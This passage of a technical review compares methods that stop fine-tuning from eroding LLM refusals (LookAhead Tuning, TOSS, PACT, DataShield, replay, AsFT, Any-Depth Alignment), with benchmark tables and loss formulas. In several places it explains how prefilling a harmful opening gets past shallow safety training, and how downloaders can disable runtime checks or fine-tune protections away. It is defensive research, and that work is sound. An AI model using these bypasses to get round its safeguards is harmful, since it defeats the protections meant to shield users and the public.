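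The cause is unknown. The most obvious candidate is a missing warm-up, since Constrained SFT without one also did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum in its original tests. Liu and colleagues list their optimizer, learning rate and batch size but don't mention a warm-up. The instructions they released with their code explain how to run ordinary fine-tuning and LookAhead Tuning, but not this baseline.

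It is therefore unsettled whether a preview protects refusals on direct requests better than the constrained loss does. The case for LookAhead Tuning is stronger on task performance. On GSM8K, the virtual variant lost 2.12 points of accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while Constrained SFT lost 7.35 points in the same experiments and 4.3 in those of Qi, Panda and colleagues, who introduced it. It is also unclear how the two methods compare when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer, because Qi, Panda and colleagues did not report that test for models fine-tuned on SAMSum or GSM8K with the constrained loss.

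A similar doubt applies to the ordinary baseline. In the earlier experiments, warm-up alone reduced harmful replies on SAMSum to 3.8%, about as low as the virtual preview did here. Running ordinary fine-tuning with warm-up would show how much the preview adds to this much simpler precaution. No one outside the original group appears to have published a rerun of any of these experiments.

### What the safety scores can miss

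Some replies neither refuse a request nor help someone planning harm, and automated judges handle such replies badly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in four Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and tested it on 1,840 harmful requests. Their main judge was Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

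Llama Guard's safety ratings were misleading mostly for models fine-tuned on ARC and BoolQ, two datasets whose answers are a single letter or word. These models often answered harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of the replies unsafe, although a lone letter can hardly help anyone do harm. For the version of Qwen-3-4B that did best on ARC, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7%, but the increase reflects a loss of capability rather than safety.

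The same mistake is less likely in the LookAhead results. Answers in GSM8K and SAMSum are whole sentences, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with the five-point scale. The opposite error seems more plausible. If a model trained on SAMSum responded to a harmful request with a one-line summary of it, GPT-4 would probably not give the response a 5, so it would count as safe even though the model never refused. This could raise the safe rate for any method that teaches the model to write short answers. SDFT would benefit less because it trains on the model's own wording, which is another reason not to give much weight to its slightly lower JSR.

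Counting refusals separately would help settle this. Liu and colleagues included a keyword-based scorer in their code, but used GPT-4's scores in the paper because they considered them more accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and tends to rise when the text is incoherent. The conference paper reports neither refusal counts nor the perplexity of the replies.

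The choice of harmful requests can matter as much as the judge. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its rate of harmful replies fell well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on a selection of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. A different set of requests probably wouldn't erase the 27-point gain on SAMSum, but it could easily change the ranking of methods that are a few points apart on HEx-PHI.

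### Cost

LookAhead Tuning adds little computation to fine-tuning. The first version of the paper reported that training time per epoch rose by 1.65% with the true preview and 2.56% with the virtual one. The revised version instead reports the increase in arithmetic operations, which averages 2.18% and 3.90% respectively. The virtual preview adds more computation because it lengthens both the prompt and the answer.

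The added text has a roughly fixed length, so it increases computation by a larger percentage for short examples. Based on the operation counts Liu and colleagues report, the virtual preview added about 5.0% on GSM8K and 3.5% on SAMSum. SDFT requires the model to write a new answer for every training example before training starts, and Constrained SFT requires the original model's probabilities for every answer token. A preview requires neither, so it is easy to try on a fine-tuning service that accepts a data file but doesn't let customers change the loss.

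## How it compares with other ways of keeping a model safe

Other defenses against the loss of refusals change the answer tokens, the choice of training examples, the weights, the training settings, or the model before or after fine-tuning. Their published scores can't be ranked against LookAhead Tuning's because Liu and colleagues tested only on harmless data, while several other teams mixed in harmful examples, and no shared benchmark appears to include LookAhead Tuning. The methods can still be compared by how they work and what they require.

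### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The simplest way to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model new opening words is to leave those words out of the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* by masking the first five tokens of every training answer. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for the rest of the answer, but it gets no gradient from predicting them. A true preview would have nearly the same effect if the model copied it perfectly.

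Masking made the model safer on HEx-PHI than ordinary fine-tuning did, though Li and colleagues call the gain minor. Since masking adds no text, this is some evidence against the idea that LookAhead Tuning works only because its training prompts contain distinctive text. The model trained with masking did worse on SlimOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, probably because it got no practice at starting an answer. The virtual preview is meant to avoid this problem.

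Li and colleagues also found damage beyond the first five tokens. At each position, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model away from the original and toward a deliberately unsafe version. The shift was largest at the start of the answer, but it was also large at some later tokens, including the seventh. It is unclear how far this applies to harmless data, because their main dataset combined 90,000 SlimOrca examples with 22,000 harmful requests and answers, and the later words of a harmful answer would teach harmful content.

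Their own method, TOSS, chooses which tokens to mask. It needs two extra models, one trained on harmful examples and one on good examples of the task, and gives each answer token the score

$$S(y_t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A high score means that the unsafe model assigns the token a much higher probability than the task model does. TOSS masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trains on the rest. GPT-4o compared the resulting model's replies with those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TOSS won 87.5% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI and 68.4% on SlimOrca. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it won 69.9% and 57.3%, respectively.

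A model can win most comparisons and still give many harmful replies. In another test TOSS won 90.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, but 53.0% of its replies were harmful, down from 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Masking a random 10% of tokens also won 65.0% of the HEx-PHI comparisons on Llama-3, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain the whole gain there. When the training data contained no openly harmful answers, TOSS won only 55.8%, about the same as SEAL, an earlier method that discards whole examples.

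### Protecting refusal words throughout the answer

PACT protects particular words wherever they occur. To find them, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version on replies that the instruct model had written to harmful requests. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all positions and replies:

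$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{safe}}(v) - P_{\text{base}}(v)\right]$$

The 50 tokens with the highest averages, including "I", "cannot" and "but", became the "safety tokens". During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for these tokens close to the original model's at every position of the answer. The original model's predictions are less useful when a training answer is harmful, because the harmful text makes the original model less likely to refuse too. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the original model makes without seeing the user's request, mainly near the start of the answer.

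Wang and colleagues tested PACT on two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, usually with 500 harmful examples among 5,000. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on GSM8K and the harmful examples, with HarmBench as the set of harmful requests:

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0 | 56.6 |
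| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5 | 81.7 |
| Constrained SFT | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| PACT | 29.5 | 80.9 |

PACT kept nearly all of the accuracy gain but left the model four times as likely as the original to give a harmful reply. It did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave no harmful replies on HarmBench.

The short list of safety tokens may not be the main reason PACT works. Wang and colleagues added its parts one at a time on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, 73.0% of replies were harmful, and restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered this only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important of those tokens lowered the rate to 51.5%, and adding the predictions made without the request lowered it to 10.5%.

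The poor result for Constrained SFT matters for LookAhead Tuning because both methods try to protect the same first tokens. Constrained SFT resisted harmful examples well in its original tests, but Wang and colleagues trained for much longer, about 7,500 small updates, which may be why it failed in their tests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that constraining the first tokens is not enough by itself. A preview would probably not help much with harmful training data either. It would make the opening of a harmful answer predictable, but the model would still learn the rest as usual.

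When the training data was harmless, PACT had little damage to prevent. Ordinary fine-tuning on AG News alone raised the rate of harmful replies on HarmBench from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered the rate to 6.0% but also reduced task accuracy by 2.3 points.

### Stock openings in reasoning models

*How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2026) cites LookAhead Tuning as a reason to keep the stock opening sentences that developers usually remove from training data. The researchers fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, adding a stock opening sentence to none, a quarter, half or all of them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of safe replies on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, rose from 60.0% with no added sentences to 66.0% when half the examples had one. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve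 on that test.

LookAhead Tuning acts only in training, though Tomar and colleagues describe its previews as guiding the model's decoding, meaning its choice of words as it writes a reply. Tomar and colleagues think stock openings help because they are hard to predict and so produce large weight updates, whereas LookAhead's previews are meant to keep those updates small. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the added sentence belongs to the prompt or the reply, which matters because the loss usually covers only the reply.

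### Filtering and replaying data

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removes the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The method averages the difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of reply to get a direction that represents compliance. It then scores each training example by how far its answer would push the model in that direction, and discards the highest-scoring 20%.

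The researchers tested the filter on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca, filtering reduced harmful replies on HEx-PHI from 34.5% to 10.3%, close to the original model's 7.9%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on Dolly, the rate fell from 70.7% to 40.7%, far above the original model's 5.9%. A rival filter that uses only gradients from the first ten answer tokens did worse in both cases. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that much of the damaging signal comes later in the answer, although the two filters also differ in other ways.

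Filtering may be less useful for the tasks used to test LookAhead Tuning, such as GSM8K and SAMSum. Alpaca and Dolly mix many kinds of request, and DataShield tends to flag open-ended questions with long answers. The examples in GSM8K or SAMSum are much more alike, so there may be no small group of them responsible for the loss of safety.

Replay mixes safety examples into the task data. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

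The comparison covers two ways of using the safety examples. One trains the model to write the supplied replies, and the other trains it to match the original model's raw scores for every possible next token. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on HarmBench, then the percentage of refusals on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
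|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 / 3.9 | 38.3 / 11.1 |
| Replay, supplied replies | 1.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 / 77.2 |
| Replay, matching the original | 46.7 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 74.9 |
| Replay, both | 7.1 / 60.5 | 1.4 / 72.3 |

Training on the supplied replies nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful replies, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original model mostly restored Mistral's old behavior, which included answering many harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar throughout, so they didn't reveal the extra refusals.

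LookAhead Tuning is closer to the matching approach, because it is meant to preserve the original model's behavior and teaches no new refusals. It should therefore be most useful when the original model is already safe, as Llama-2-7B-Chat is on direct requests. It might also preserve a tendency to refuse harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

### Limiting weight changes

AsFT restricts the direction in which fine-tuning can move the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained model and treat the difference as the direction of safety training. If $\Delta W$ is the change made by fine-tuning and $C_\perp$ selects the part of it perpendicular to that direction, the loss becomes

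$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert C_\perp \Delta W \rVert^2$$

AsFT needs no safety examples, but it needs the base model's weights, which developers don't always release. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 1,000 AG News examples, a tenth of them replaced with harmful ones, AsFT reduced harmful replies from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering accuracy. Without harmful examples, the rate fell only from 2.4% to 1.6%.

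The explanation for AsFT is less convincing than these results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to the direction of safety training. But random directions were nearly perpendicular to it too, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.008, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. AsFT may therefore penalize most of any update and work partly by keeping all weight changes small.

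AsFT also did badly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for PACT. After training on GSM8K with harmful examples, the model gave 95.0% harmful replies on HarmBench with AsFT and 87.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the rate with AsFT was only 7.0%. A defense that works well in its original paper can fail on another model, and the published results for LookAhead Tuning cover only one model.

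### Choosing better training settings

Some of the damage may be avoidable without any special defense. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimization choices often cause the loss of safety. They reduced unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, while maintaining task performance, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They tested Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, and identified unsafe replies by matching keywords.

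They also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during training, which requires no safety data. The averaging smooths out abrupt changes and keeps the model closer to its starting point. The argument fits the warm-up results on SAMSum and adds to the doubt about how much LookAhead Tuning would improve on a well-tuned baseline.

### Preserving shallow safety or deepening it

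LookAhead Tuning tries to keep the protection a model already has. If that protection covers only the start of a reply, preserving it perfectly still leaves the rest exposed. For a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first $k$ tokens times the probability of the continuation:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

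Shallow safety training mainly makes a model less likely to begin a harmful answer, so an attacker who supplies the opening gets past most of the protection. LookAhead's training examples never show a harmful answer breaking off into a refusal, so they don't teach the model to stop partway. Even a fine-tuning method that left the model's safety behavior unchanged would leave it as exposed to supplied openings as it was before.

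Qi, Panda and colleagues addressed this weakness with what they call safety recovery examples. They built 256 examples from harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. Otherwise, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal. They also trained it on ordinary Alpaca requests, paired with the original model's answers, to preserve its usual behavior.

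After this training, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% following a five-token opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% following a 40-token opening. The model's general answers became only slightly worse, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

A developer could train a model on recovery examples first and then use LookAhead Tuning for the task, but no one seems to have tested this. The preview might not preserve the new protection, because it mainly limits changes to the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that their more deeply aligned version of Llama-2 lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. But in *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse partway through a reply, and only 50 steps of training on Alpaca reduced its refusals after a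 100-token harmful opening from 90% to 10%.

Any-Depth Alignment instead checks the reply while the model is writing it. Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few special tokens, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests right after them. The method inserts these tokens again at intervals during the reply. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the software stops the reply if they contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's internal state at the inserted tokens to label the reply as harmful or not.

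Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested both versions with Gemma-2-9B on HEx-PHI requests, starting each reply with a 500-token harmful opening. The ordinary model refused 1.3% of the time, and the model with deeper safety training refused 47.0% of the time. Inserting the tokens raised the ordinary model's refusals to 79.2%, and the classifier stopped 99.7% of the replies. With 100-token openings, the classifier still caught more than 99% of replies after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model still represents harmful requests as harmful even when it no longer refuses them.

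The method works only if the operator controls the software that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open model and supplies the start of its answer can also turn the check off. Training on recovery examples changes the weights, so it offers some protection even then, although an attacker could still remove that protection with more fine-tuning.

### The methods side by side

The table gives one result for each method. The rates come from different models, requests and judges, so only the two figures in the same row can be compared.

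| Method | Needed beyond the task data | Harmful examples in the task data? | Harmful replies without → with the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookAhead, virtual preview | A stock phrase | No | 30.9 → 3.3 |
| TOSS | Harmful and task examples, two extra models | Usually | 87.6 → 53.0 |
| PACT | Original and base models, harmful requests | Usually | 94.5 → 29.5 |
| DataShield | 100 harmful requests with paired replies | No | 34.5 → 10.3 |
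| Replay, supplied replies (Mistral-7B) | 500 safety examples | No | 69.6 → 1.0 |
| AsFT | The base model's weights | Usually | 17.6 → 4.0 |
| Better training settings | Trial runs | No | 16 → about 5 |
| Recovery examples | 256 safety examples, ordinary requests | No task training | 42.1 → 2.8, after a 5-token opening |
| Any-Depth Alignment, classifier | Labeled conversations, control of the software | No task training | 98.7 → 0.3 not refused, after a 500-token opening |
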